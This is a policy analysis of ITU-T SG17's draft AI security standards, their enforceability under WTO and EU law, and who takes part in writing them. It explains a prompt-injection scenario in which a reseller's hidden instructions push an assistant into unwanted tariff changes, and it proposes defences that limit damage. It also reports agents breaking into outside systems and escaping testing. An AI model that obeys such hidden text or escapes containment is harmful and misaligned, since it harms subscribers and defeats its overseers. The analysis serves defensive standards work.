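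| The assistant shall never follow a hidden instruction | Impossible, because nobody can try every text | No known technique meets it |
| The supplier shall take measures against prompt injection | Look for at least one measure | A one-line warning to the model would be enough |
| No more than 1% of 3,000 adaptive attempts shall succeed | Run the attempts | The result applies to one version and one kind of attacker |
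| The billing system shall not change a tariff until the subscriber confirms it on a separate screen | Send billing a change without a confirmation | It covers only one kind of damage |

The last version limits the damage instead of requiring immunity, and it is much easier to test. An assessor can replace the model with a short script that always requests an unwanted tariff change. If the billing system rejects every request that the subscriber has not confirmed, the protection works whatever an attacker makes the model request. The test assumes that the attack on the model has already succeeded, so the assessor needs no attack budget.

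SG17 has opened a draft, X.sr-AIapi, that could contain such limits. It covers the interfaces through which other programs use AI services, and ITU-T describes its controls as "verifiable". These controls include rules on which capabilities a caller may use and combine. For example, an assistant might be allowed to read subscribers' records in one task and send external email in another, but not do both in the same task. If a hidden instruction made the assistant read a record, it then couldn't email the contents to a stranger during that task.

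The early text of X.LLMCC takes a less promising approach to the same danger. It lists malicious content in a knowledge base as a threat and requires that updates come from authorized publishers and arrive unaltered. The reseller in the earlier example is an authorized publisher, so its article with hidden instructions would meet both requirements.

Limits on damage restrict an assistant's actions, but its words can also do harm. If the hidden instruction makes the assistant praise the reseller's premium tariff, the subscriber may be persuaded to press the confirmation button. Someone also has to foresee each harmful action and decide where to set the limit.

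A sensible standard would therefore combine two of the four versions. It would set fixed limits on actions that are damaging or hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. For the remaining risks, it would require the supplier to publish the measured attack success rate, the attack budget and the system version tested. The operator could judge whether a 1% rate was acceptable for its own service.

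### Subjects without a finished text

Four subjects deserve particular attention because the possible harm is serious and SG17 has no AI-specific Recommendation in force on any of them.

Older access and encryption controls apply to a model's parameter files as they do to any valuable data. X.LLMCC would add theft protection designed for models. The owner would release the decryption key only to approved software, so a thief who copied the encrypted model from a rented server could not use it. The method cannot stop a competitor from copying a model's behaviour through ordinary queries, and it offers little protection against an insider authorized to approve the software.

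SG17 has several drafts on foundation models, but none of the titles on its lists of new work from December 2025 and June 2026 refers to a capability threshold above which a model would need stronger protection. One level of protection is unlikely to suit all models, because a stolen tariff assistant would embarrass the operator, while a stolen model that can find and exploit software flaws could help criminals attack thousands of organizations. The planned report on language models' abilities in cyberattacks, XSTR.OCC-LLM, could help to distinguish between such models, but it could not require stronger protection for the more dangerous ones.

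SG17 might hesitate to go further because Resolution 130 keeps the ITU out of national security policy. SG17 could still define levels of technical protection for model files and let governments or companies decide which level each model needs.

**Incident reporting.** ITU-T's *Guidelines for security incident management of generative artificial intelligence services* (2025), the entry for draft X.sim-gAI, covers how service providers prepare for, detect, respond to and learn from incidents. The draft's target date is December 2027. ITU-T's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI* (2026) shows that contributors were still revising the baseline text in August 2026.

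The public summary does not mention reporting an incident to others, which is a separate task from managing it inside a company. Suppose the reseller uploaded the same article to five operators' knowledge bases. The first operator to discover it could warn the others, but would need a common way to describe the article, the affected model and the unwanted action. ETSI lists a text on this subject, with a "common incident expression" for AI. SG17 could refer to that format and focus on when a provider should send a report, since a single unexplained tariff change might be a simple mistake.

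**Harmful behaviour without an attacker.** A model can act against its instructions even when nobody has attacked it, as some of the agent incidents of 2026 suggest. Most of SG17's AI texts deal with cases where somebody poisons the data, tampers with the input or steals the model. The mandate of Question 16/17 could also cover cases without an attacker, since it mentions "unintended behaviour" alongside misuse.

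The main text on the subject is XSTR.magAI-behavior, a planned technical report on "misaligned" behaviour and its consequences for cybersecurity. ITU-T says the report draws on system cards, the documents in which developers describe tests of their models. It also relies on a mathematical link between a system with several objectives and a group of people making a joint choice, where each objective corresponds to a voter.

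For example, suppose an agent has to choose between three plans, A, B and C. It has been told to save time, save money and protect customers' data:

| Objective | Best plan | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save time | A | B | C |
| Save money | B | C | A |
| Protect data | C | A | B |

Plan A ranks above B on two of the three objectives, B ranks above C on two, and C ranks above A on two, so no plan wins by simple majority. If the agent compares the plans in pairs and drops each loser, its choice depends on which pair it compares first and may surprise its owner, even though every objective is reasonable.

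This is a useful warning for anyone who tests the objectives one at a time. It may not explain much about current models, because a language model does not necessarily rank plans separately for each objective. The report will have to show that the comparison predicts behaviour developers have observed.

Here too, limits on damage are the most practical requirement available now because they work regardless of the cause. The operator still has to find the cause afterwards to decide whether to block a reseller or replace the model.

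### Why X.2211 took 33 months

According to ITU's work programme, X.2211 was registered on 20 September 2023, almost 33 months before SG17 determined it. If governments approve it in January 2027, the whole process will have taken 40 months.

Drafting caused most of the delay. It took about 33 of the 40 months, and consulting governments took about seven. International standards on new subjects often take this long, and ISO/IEC needed about four years for its guidance on AI threats. But slow drafting is a particular problem when the text names specific attacks or defences. SG17 began X.2211 more than a year before it regarded AI agents as a separate topic, so its editors had to deal with a major change in the technology while drafting.

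SG17 has tried to speed up its work with "content weeks", in which experts work on drafts between the main meetings. ITU reports that members reopened half of the outcomes of the first one, held in spring 2026, but modified only 10%. Reopening them probably meant repeating some old discussions, although it also gave absent members a chance to find mistakes. Question 16/17 then deferred some contributions on AI security from June to the second content week, planned for September in Chongqing.

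SG17 can respond to new products more quickly with technical reports. In June 2026 it opened one on OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents. The report, XSTR.stv-OC, is to cover threats such as prompt injection and memory poisoning, and to provide a basis for attacker models. A good attacker model would define what the tester may know and do, which is part of the attack budget that the evaluation texts need.

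SG17 could make better use of this difference in speed. A Recommendation could contain the duties that are likely to last, such as limits on an agent's permissions and a duty to publish test results. A separate technical report could list current attacks and testing methods, and SG17 could revise it at a single meeting without asking governments to approve the Recommendation again. However, suppliers could ignore the report unless the Recommendation required them to use a particular edition, and that edition would eventually become outdated too.

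### Four drafts on data security in generative AI

At least four unfinished SG17 drafts, including X.LLMCC, deal with data security in generative AI. Three others appear in ITU-T's *Requirements for guidelines for data interaction security in training and inference stages* (2025), *Security Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Life Cycle* (2025) and *Security control methods for data of large language models* (2026).

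| Draft | Approach | Supporters | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.LLMCC | Process the data and run the model inside protected hardware | Alibaba, CAICT, vivo, OPPO, ZTE | December 2027 |
| X.rg-dis | Inspect training data, users' input and the model's output | China Mobile, China Unicom | December 2027 |
| X.sg-GenAId | Manage data through seven stages, from planning to decommissioning | China Unicom | October 2027 |
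| X.scm-llm | Identify threats to data and choose controls | China Mobile, CAICT | First quarter of 2028 |

Suppose a subscriber mentions an illness while explaining a late payment, and the operator wants to use the conversation to train a model. All four drafts could apply. Under X.LLMCC, the operator would train the model on protected hardware. Under X.rg-dis, it would look for the medical detail before training and again in the assistant's answers. X.sg-GenAId would cover the conversation from collection to deletion, and X.scm-llm would cover the risk that the model memorizes the conversation.

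X.LLMCC clearly adds something, because it explains how to use one specific technology. X.rg-dis also has a fairly distinct purpose, since it describes inspection functions that a company could build or buy. The overlap between X.sg-GenAId and X.scm-llm is harder to justify. Both identify threats to data during the development and use of generative models, and both offer measures against them. X.sg-GenAId arranges the subject by stage and is not limited to language models, but a single text could include both the stages and the controls.

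The drafts may also divide the same work into different stages. X.sg-GenAId has seven life-cycle stages, adapted from an ISO/IEC standard. They don't match the six in X.2211 or the six in the mandate of Question 16/17. An operator following all of these texts would need its own table to match the stages.

SG17 asks proposers of a new draft to compare it with existing work. The proposal for X.LLMCC compares it with X.2211, X.2213 and two IETF texts, among others. It does not mention X.rg-dis or X.sg-GenAId, which SG17 accepted at the same meeting. The proposers may not have seen those drafts in time, so the best time to compare them would have been just after the meeting.

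The problem extends beyond data. ITU-T's *Guidelines for Preventing and Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* covers attacks on language models in virtual worlds and digital twins (computer models of physical systems). A headset may give an attacker new kinds of input to manipulate, but many of the defences will be the same as for an ordinary chatbot. ITU-T's *AI security management framework* (2025), a planned technical report that Brazil, Egypt and Malaysia support, covers governance, risk assessment and controls throughout development. It could easily repeat parts of X.2211 and ISO/IEC's standard on AI management.

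With separate drafts, a small group of experts can finish a short text without waiting for agreement on a long one, and a specialist can find the relevant advice more easily. But every draft needs editors, meeting time and reviewers, and editors have to repeat any change to a shared definition in each draft that uses it. SG17 could prepare a table comparing its four data drafts, like the one it requested from the IETF for agents. It could also merge X.scm-llm with X.sg-GenAId unless the editors can name requirements that belong in only one of them.

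## Does anyone have to follow these standards?

SG17 Recommendations are voluntary, but national laws, licences, public tenders and private contracts can make them binding. ITU texts are at a disadvantage in the European Union because the AI Act gives special legal weight to standards from three European bodies.

### How a Recommendation becomes binding

The closest thing to a general duty is a clause in the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on international services. Under the treaty, ITU Recommendations do not have the same legal status as the treaty itself, but operators should comply with the relevant ones "to the greatest extent practicable". A clause this weak would be hard to enforce against an operator that ignored X.1051.

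ITU reports that companies generally comply anyway, partly because Recommendations guarantee that networks can connect. This is a strong reason to follow a signalling standard, since a network that ignores it may be unable to complete calls, but a much weaker reason to follow one on AI security. An AI assistant with no protection against hidden instructions connects to a billing system just as well as a protected one, so compliance with SG17's AI texts depends more on somebody making them compulsory.

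If governments approve X.2211, a telecom regulator could use a mobile operator's licence to make the standard's "required" clauses binding for any AI system that can change a subscriber's account. An operator that breached them would risk a fine or even the loss of its licence.

Public procurement is a gentler way to get suppliers to follow a standard. A ministry that wants a chatbot can make conformity with a Recommendation a condition of its tender. Suppliers are still free to ignore the Recommendation, but they can't win that contract if they do.

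Contracts can have the same effect between companies. Operators' interconnection agreements often cite ITU-T Recommendations on signalling and numbering, and the mobile operator could similarly require its model developer to meet X.2211. The contract would need to specify the edition, the assessor and the consequences of failure, because the Recommendation does not specify these.

### India's rule on digital certificates

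Indian law gives legal force to an SG17 standard, X.509. Under the Information Technology Act, a company that issues digital signature certificates needs a licence from a government controller. Rule 7 of the Information Technology (Certifying Authorities) Rules of 2000 requires those certificates to conform to version 3 of X.509. It also lists what each certificate must contain, including a serial number, the issuer's name, the validity period and the subscriber's public key. The rule is slightly older than SG17, which took over X.509 in 2001.

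India's rule is workable because software can check an X.509 certificate's format in a fraction of a second, and because version 3 has remained in use since the 1990s, so a reference to it has not become outdated. SG17's AI texts have neither advantage so far. If a regulator copied the 2024 draft's duty to find "abnormal" training data into a licence, the duty would be as binding as India's rule, but the regulator would have trouble showing that anyone had broken it.

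### The World Trade Organization rule

International trade law gives governments a reason to use standards like these when they regulate. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are about to be completed. A government may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. If a regulation serves such an aim and follows the standard, under Article 2.5 it is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that objects has to prove otherwise.

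In 2002 Peru used this rule to win a case against the European Communities, which had reserved the name "sardines" for one species. An international food standard allowed the name for other species too, including the one Peru exported. The standard was voluntary, but the European regulation had to be based on it.

A country might set its own security requirements for imported cameras with built-in AI. Once X.2211 is a Recommendation, an exporting country could ask why those requirements differ from it. The exporting country could arguably ask even now, since governments may decide on X.2211 in January.

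The rule has several limits:

- It covers goods. A chatbot that a foreign company provides online is more likely to fall under the WTO's agreement on services, which has looser obligations on standards.
- It does not oblige any government to regulate AI security in the first place.
- It does not rank international standards, so a government could choose between ISO/IEC 27090 and X.2211.
- A vague standard constrains very little, because almost any national rule can claim to be based on it.

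Enforcement is also weaker than it was in 2002. The WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019 and can no longer hear appeals, so a losing government can block a final ruling by appealing.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets separate security duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as a bank's model for deciding who gets a loan. The mobile operator's assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

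The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. The draft European standard prEN 18282 uses the same five verbs as its headings.

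Article 15 does not name prompt injection. Suppose a mortgage broker uploads a customer's documents to a bank with a hidden instruction to approve the loan. The broker has permission to upload documents, so the supplier of the bank's AI system might argue that no unauthorized party was involved. The better reading is that the broker had no authority to alter the model's output, and that the hidden text is an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Settling this in a standard could be far less expensive than settling it in court.

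Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, their developers must test the models against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". This must cover the physical infrastructure as well as the model, so it includes protecting the parameter files from theft from a data centre.

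Neither article sets a threshold for compliance. Nolte's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies shortcomings in both and tries to connect their legal terms with those of machine learning research. The Act leaves much of the missing detail to standards, so it matters which organizations' standards count under it.

### Why an ITU text cannot be a harmonised standard

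A company that follows a *harmonised standard* gets a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, in practice, authorities then have to prove that the company does not comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and only after the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard.

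The ITU cannot issue harmonised standards under EU law. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a harmonised standard as a European standard that the Commission has requested to support EU legislation. A European standard must come from a European standardisation organisation, and the regulation's annex lists only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

The same regulation recognizes the ITU as an international standardisation body, alongside ISO and IEC, so an ITU Recommendation starts from the same position as an ISO/IEC standard. The Commission can update the annex only when the three European bodies it lists change their names or structure, so adding the ITU would take new legislation. The Commission planned to propose a revision of the regulation by the end of September 2026, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, but a revision might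 not change the list.

ETSI's EN 304 223 is a European standard, but the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk AI. So a company that follows EN 304 223 is not presumed to comply with Article 15 of the EU AI Act.

An ITU text could still enter EU law indirectly. CEN, CENELEC or ETSI could copy its clauses or adopt it whole, as they often do with ISO/IEC standards. *Article 41* allows the European Commission to set its own "common specifications", broadly if the European bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text. The EU also has cybersecurity certification schemes, which can refer to international standards. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.40-42*, certification under such a scheme gives a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

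| Way in for an ITU text | Who has to act | What a company gains by following it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption as a harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity |
| Common specifications | The Commission | Presumption of conformity |
| EU cybersecurity certification | The Commission and the scheme's certifiers | Presumption on cybersecurity |
| The company's own evidence | The company | No presumption, so it has to convince the authority |

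An ITU standard is easier to adopt when ISO/IEC publishes the same text. In 2021 CEN and CENELEC adopted the earlier edition of ISO/IEC 27017, which has the same text as the ITU's X.1631, as a European standard. It carried the ISO/IEC name, so many users probably did not know they were following an ITU text. X.2211 has no ISO/IEC version and would need a sponsor in one of the European committees to become a European standard.

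The last route in the table has some chance of working for general-purpose models. The European Commission reports that it and the Member States have accepted a voluntary Code of Practice as an adequate way to show compliance. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means", and it could offer an ITU Recommendation as part of that evidence.

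### When the EU duties apply

The security duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as recruitment and loan decisions. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. The original date was 2 August 2027.

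A system on the market before its deadline is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Standards are formally voluntary under the Act. But the regulation lists their late arrival as one of the main reasons for the delay, so lawmakers evidently did not think companies could manage without them.

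The duties for general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission could also withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

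So far the Commission has used only the mildest of these powers. It has twice asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents in which their agents broke into outside systems. The second request covered how many incidents there were, how many affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. 黃 (2026) reports in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* that both companies have replied and that the Commission has found no infringement and imposed no fine. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

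The companies have a serious defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, considers the exemption clear. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply once a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. 黃 adds that the official pointed to one victim, the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. If the Commission's view prevails, containment during testing will become a legal concern for every large developer. SG17 has no finished text on such containment.

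### Who could certify an AI system?

A certificate for X.2211 would be premature because governments have not approved the text. Of SG17's main AI texts, only the guidelines in X.1753 are in force. A supplier can declare that it follows X.1753, and a customer can hire a laboratory to check. The result would be the laboratory's own opinion unless the supplier and customer first agreed on what counts as a pass.

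No certification scheme for SG17's AI texts is widely known, although a national laboratory or private auditor could offer one without involving the ITU. The mandate of Question 16/17 includes toolkits for certification, so SG17 may eventually provide a common basis for such schemes.

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management, already has such a basis. Certification to it works roughly as follows:

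1. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks that a certification company is competent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the companies that do these audits.
2. The certification company audits the organization's documents and then its actual practice.
3. If the organization passes, it receives a certificate, normally for three years, with a smaller audit each year.

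Amazon's cloud division announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. Anthropic's agents still broke into outside systems the next year. The certificate does not cover the models themselves, so the break-ins don't show that the audit was poor.

The certificate also has limited value under the AI Act. The European Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 inconsistent with the quality management system that the Act requires, and has requested a separate standard. A bank's loan model will not need an outside certificate anyway, because the Act lets providers of most high-risk systems in Annex III, including those for credit decisions, assess those systems themselves.

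For a customer choosing a supplier today, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the more useful document, as long as the customer also tests the product. A good X.2211 certificate could eventually be more informative, because the draft sets requirements for the AI system itself.

### Countries with few regulators and engineers

Free standards matter most to regulators with little money and few specialists. Anyone can download most ITU-T Recommendations in force for free, and a regulator in Senegal or Peru can work from an official French or Spanish version. ISO/IEC 42001 costs around 200 Swiss francs. ETSI publishes EN 304 223 for free, but in English.

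An ITU text also gives a small country some protection in a trade dispute, because the country can point to an international standard instead of defending rules of its own. The ITU has tried to help such countries take part in the drafting through a programme called Bridging the Standardization Gap, which includes its *Annex to Guidelines on the Establishment of a National Standardization Secretariat* (2014).

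The price of the text is small compared with the cost of the staff time needed to check compliance. Suppose a regulator has three engineers and 40 licensed operators, each with several AI systems. If a full assessment takes ten working days per operator, assessing them all takes 400 days, or about 60% of the three engineers' working year. Vague requirements add to this work because every operator can dispute the result.

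The regulator would do better to start with a few conditions that it can test quickly. Checking that a billing system rejects tariff changes the subscriber has not confirmed might take half a day per operator, or 20 days in all. The regulator could treat the other clauses of X.2211 as advice until somebody publishes tests for them. It should also cite a dated edition, so that its licences do not change automatically when the ITU revises the standard.

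Requiring a foreign certificate would save the regulator time, but companies would have to pay for it. A multinational supplier may already have a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, while a local firm with ten employees might have to spend a large share of its annual profit on one. Several small countries could instead share a laboratory and accept one another's results, which would work best if they all adopted the same short list of conditions.

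## Should the ITU write AI security standards?

The ITU has a good case for writing AI security standards for telecom operators and the regulators that license them. Its case is much weaker for the protocols that AI agents use on the internet, and for general requirements that another body has already published. The ITU's main critics accept some ITU work on AI, and disagree with its supporters mostly about where that work should stop.

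### The case for an ITU role

Supporters argue first that the ITU gives governments a formal role in setting standards. Any of its 194 Member States can send experts to SG17, propose a text and object to one before approval. Governments have no such role at the IETF, where people take part as individuals.

ITU standards would matter most when an AI service crosses borders. Suppose an AI agent buys from a shop, and the agent's provider, the shop and the customer's bank are in three different countries. An IETF protocol can carry their messages correctly, but a regulator who receives a complaint also needs records that the other two countries accept. SG17 could define what those records must contain, but it cannot decide who is liable, because Resolution 130 leaves legal policy to governments.

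ITU standards are also mostly free, which helps a regulator with a small budget, although the IETF and ETSI don't charge for theirs either. SG17's telecom experience is a better argument for ITU standards. Its members have worked with certificates, operator networks and fraud for decades, and that experience applies well to agent identity and protecting model files. It has helped less with hidden instructions, which the older Recommendations do not stop.

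Broadband Breakfast's *Global Cooperation Needed to Manage Space Resources, Says ITU Chief* reports that ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin points to the organization's output of about 140 AI-related standards, with another hundred in progress. These figures cover the whole ITU, so they are a poor guide to the state of AI security.

SG17's leadership puts more weight on attracting customers. In its account of the December 2025 meeting, ITU names the financial companies State Street, AXA and JPMorgan among the new participants and calls their presence "strategic in the long term". A bank that helps write a standard can require its suppliers to follow it, which may do more for adoption than improving the standard's text would.

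In principle, developing countries have the most to gain from AI security standards written at the ITU. A country without a large AI company has little influence over what OpenAI or Alibaba builds, but its government already has a seat at the ITU. ISO offers a similar route, since it also has members in most countries, but those members are standards institutes, whereas a country's telecom ministry or regulator usually represents it at the ITU.

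### The case against a larger one

The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, sets out the main objections in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). The society wants to keep the "multistakeholder model", in which governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society all take part in running the internet. Under this model, the IETF writes protocols and ICANN, another nonprofit, coordinates domain names. The society fears that governments will use ITU resolutions to move such work into the ITU, where only governments can vote.

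Its argument about openness is particularly strong for security. Anyone can read an IETF draft and point out a flaw, with "no membership or fees required". A company normally pays about 31,800 Swiss francs a year for full access to ITU-T, although universities and many small companies pay much less. An independent researcher who suspects a mistake in X.2211 cannot read the determined text before governments decide on it.

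A second objection is that the ITU has gradually expanded beyond its original subject, international telecommunications. The society traces the ITU's move into information technology and internet studies to the Plenipotentiary Conference of 1998. Each later step may have been reasonable, but together they have involved the ITU in subjects that other organizations already handle. For this reason, the society opposed making cybersecurity a thematic priority in the ITU's Strategic Plan. It also wants the ITU to avoid duplicating other United Nations work on cybersecurity.

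The society does not want the ITU to abandon AI. It supports studies on AI that are "scoped to ITU's technical remit" and coordinated with work under way elsewhere. SG17's drafts fare differently under these two conditions:

- X.2212, on federated machine learning, would probably meet both. Operators could use it to train a fraud detector together, and the subject is plainly technical.
- X.2211, on AI systems in general, meets the first but has trouble with the second, because it largely duplicates ETSI's EN 304 223.
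- The trust control plane for agents is the hardest case. Its overall model could help regulators, but detailed messages between agents would collide with the OAuth work at the IETF.

The Internet Society also has an interest in the outcome, since it is the IETF's parent organization. Its argument is strongest where another body already does the work, but no multistakeholder organization manages AI security as ICANN manages domain names. Keeping the ITU out would not by itself give five operators in five countries the common method they need to warn one another about a malicious help article.

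ICANN (2026) took a similar position before the conference in Doha. It said it aimed to support the multistakeholder model and keep the internet interoperable worldwide, and it listed "AI/Security" among the issues to watch.

### Where governments stand

The United States supports the ITU's leadership but wants a narrow mandate. In February, Arielle Roth, head of the US government's telecommunications agency, promised to fight any attempt to turn the ITU into an internet regulator, according to Convergencialatina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026). Roth also backed Bogdan-Martin, an American, for a second term.

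The US proposal on Resolution 214, the ITU's 2022 resolution on AI, went further. It would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* reports that the proposal would also have removed references to shared concerns and barred the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics.

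The effect of that ban would depend on how broadly "support" is interpreted. Under a narrow reading, the ban would stop the ITU from drafting model AI laws but would not affect X.2211. A broad reading could block almost any AI standard, because a regulator may later make the standard a licence condition. Either reading could block SG17's planned report on managing AI security, since the report covers governance inside an organization.

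European governments want similar limits but do not object to AI governance as such. The Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), which EU ministers approved in June, supports an ITU that stays within its mandate and avoids duplication. On AI, it backs the ITU's work with other UN agencies on sustainable development, such as the AI for Good summits. On cybersecurity, it favours awareness raising, technical assistance and training. It supports technical standards for secure telecommunications but has no specific line on AI security standards.

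*European Preparations for PP-26* (Mattsson and von der Emden, 2026) reports that CEPT, the wider European group of telecom administrations, had agreed on only three common proposals by 30 April. All three would leave existing resolutions unchanged, and none concerned AI or cybersecurity, which were still under discussion.

China openly favours a larger role for the formal international bodies. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for faster work on AI standards through ISO, IEC and the ITU, with industry taking part. The plan covers safety, industrial uses and ethics, including one of the subjects the US proposal would have excluded. China also proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization that month, so it is not relying on the ITU alone.

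South Korea has shown its support mainly through its work. In December 2025 it hosted an International AI Standards Summit in Seoul, which ISO, IEC and the ITU organized. Its government also supports X.2211.

One of the African states' proposals for Doha, submitted on 7 November, was an amendment on how the ITU reviews the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The proposal was not about AI, but the treaty matters for AI standards because it places a weak duty on operators to comply with relevant ITU Recommendations. If governments renegotiated the treaty, some could try to strengthen that duty.

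The EU and the Internet Society both opposed a conference to renegotiate the International Telecommunication Regulations, an ITU treaty. At the last such conference, in 2012, 89 of the countries attending signed the new text and 55 did not, largely because of disputes over the internet. A second split could leave countries with different obligations to follow the same AI standard.

### Who takes part

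Every ITU Member State has the right to take part in SG17, but most do not. The June 2026 meeting had 410 participants from 54 countries, and 42 Member States, about 22% of the ITU's membership, sent official government delegations.

The table shows where the written contributions came from. ITU appears to divide joint contributions among countries, which would explain the fractions.

| Source | December 2025 | June 2026 | Share in June |
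|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of Korea | 75.5 | 78.3 | 35% |
| China | 84.5 | 72.6 | 33% |
| United Kingdom | 9 | 18.5 | 8% |
| India | 12 | 11 | 5% |
| Japan | 8.5 | 10 | 5% |
| African countries | 7 | 8.3 | 4% |
| EU countries | 6.5 | 3 | 1% |
| United States | 4 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Others | 14 | 18.3 | 8% |
| Total | 221 | 221 | 100% |

South Korea and China together supplied 68% of contributions in June, down from 72% in December. ITU's summary puts the Asia-Pacific region's share in June at 83%, but its count of 172.9 contributions makes it 78%. The 83% was probably left over from the December summary, where it was correct.

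These figures only modestly support the claim that the ITU gives developing countries a voice. Seven African countries contributed in June, up from five in December, and Ghana submitted more than the United States. But the seven together submitted fewer than nine contributions. Delegates can speak at a meeting without submitting a contribution, so the table misses some influence, although a delegation that submits no text usually has to react to someone else's.

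EU countries also do little in SG17 to advance their own policy. Their ministers want ITU standards to respect human rights and avoid duplication, but EU countries submitted only three of the 221 contributions, half as many as Ukraine. A government worried about duplication could submit a contribution of a few pages asking SG17 to compare X.2211 with EN 304 223.

These counts cover all of SG17's subjects, including cars and quantum cryptography, and give a short comment the same weight as a complete draft. They may also understate the role of American companies. Broadcom and Cognizant, for example, take part in SG17's work through European offices, and the ITU may count their contributions under other countries. The United States' single contribution in June is more striking given that, as Broadband Breakfast reports, it has more private-sector participants in the ITU than any other country,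 although only eight of its universities are members.

Some AI developers take part in ITU-T's work. Amazon joined ITU-T as a Sector Member in 2025, Alibaba supports several of the AI drafts, and a Huawei employee is a vice-chair of the focus group on agents. The software company ServiceNow joined as an Associate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the new members that ITU named in December or the listed supporters of SG17's six main AI texts. These companies run some of the most widely used models and have detailed evidence about how attacks on those models succeed, so without them SG17 has to rely largely on what they publish.

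SG17 has tried to broaden participation by inviting outside experts. Their number rose from 9 in April 2025 to 37 in December, then fell to 20 the following June. According to ITU, SG17 has also attracted 13 new ITU-T members since the 2024 assembly. That is a useful gain, but SG17 will need these members to write and review drafts as well as attend meetings.

### Does a large share of the proposals mean control?

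South Korea and China are separate governments with different interests, so their combined 68% share does not belong to a single bloc. China's share in June was 33%. SG17 works by consensus, so even a much larger share would not let one country force the approval of a text.

The group also turns some proposals away, but its screening is not very strict. It accepted 126 (88%) of the 143 work items proposed in December and June. ITU doesn't say who proposed the other 17 or why they failed, and some may return in a better form.

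Approval is much harder to dominate. All 12 draft Recommendations that Question 16/17 opened in June are to follow the traditional approval process, which gives every government a veto. The watermarking draft X.2210 failed in June even though it had large Chinese supporters.

The earlier dispute over "New IP" suggests the same. In 2019 Huawei, with Chinese operators and China's industry ministry, asked the ITU to begin work on this redesign of the internet's basic protocols. European governments, the IETF and others objected, partly because they feared it would give network operators more control over users. The ITU did not adopt the programme, although parts of it later reappeared under other names.

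Researchers disagree about how to interpret such efforts. Hoffmann, Lazanski and Taylor, in *Standardising the splinternet* (2020), treat New IP and related proposals as part of a Chinese strategy that could fragment the internet. Nanni's *The 'China' question in mobile Internet standard-making* (2021) draws on expert interviews and finds that Chinese companies have gained influence largely by working within existing institutions. Nanni studied mobile and internet standards more broadly, so the findings may not apply to a UN body where governments decide. Neither work covers SG17's current AI drafts.

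The more realistic concern is that whoever writes the first draft controls the agenda. They choose its terms, its list of threats and the order of its clauses, and other members then spend their time amending that text. A government can veto a bad requirement, but a veto doesn't help if no one proposes a good one, such as a pass mark for prompt injection tests.

Small delegations have particular trouble keeping up. The June meeting had 126 sessions over seven days, with four session slots a day, so one expert could attend at most 28 sessions, or 22%. A country with a single delegate would have to choose between AI security and mobile networks, while a large delegation could cover both.

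Technical reports are also not subject to the formal veto. Six of the 18 items that Question 16/17 opened in June are reports or similar texts that SG17 can finish by agreement. Later Recommendations may reuse their definitions after most of the debate about them has ended.

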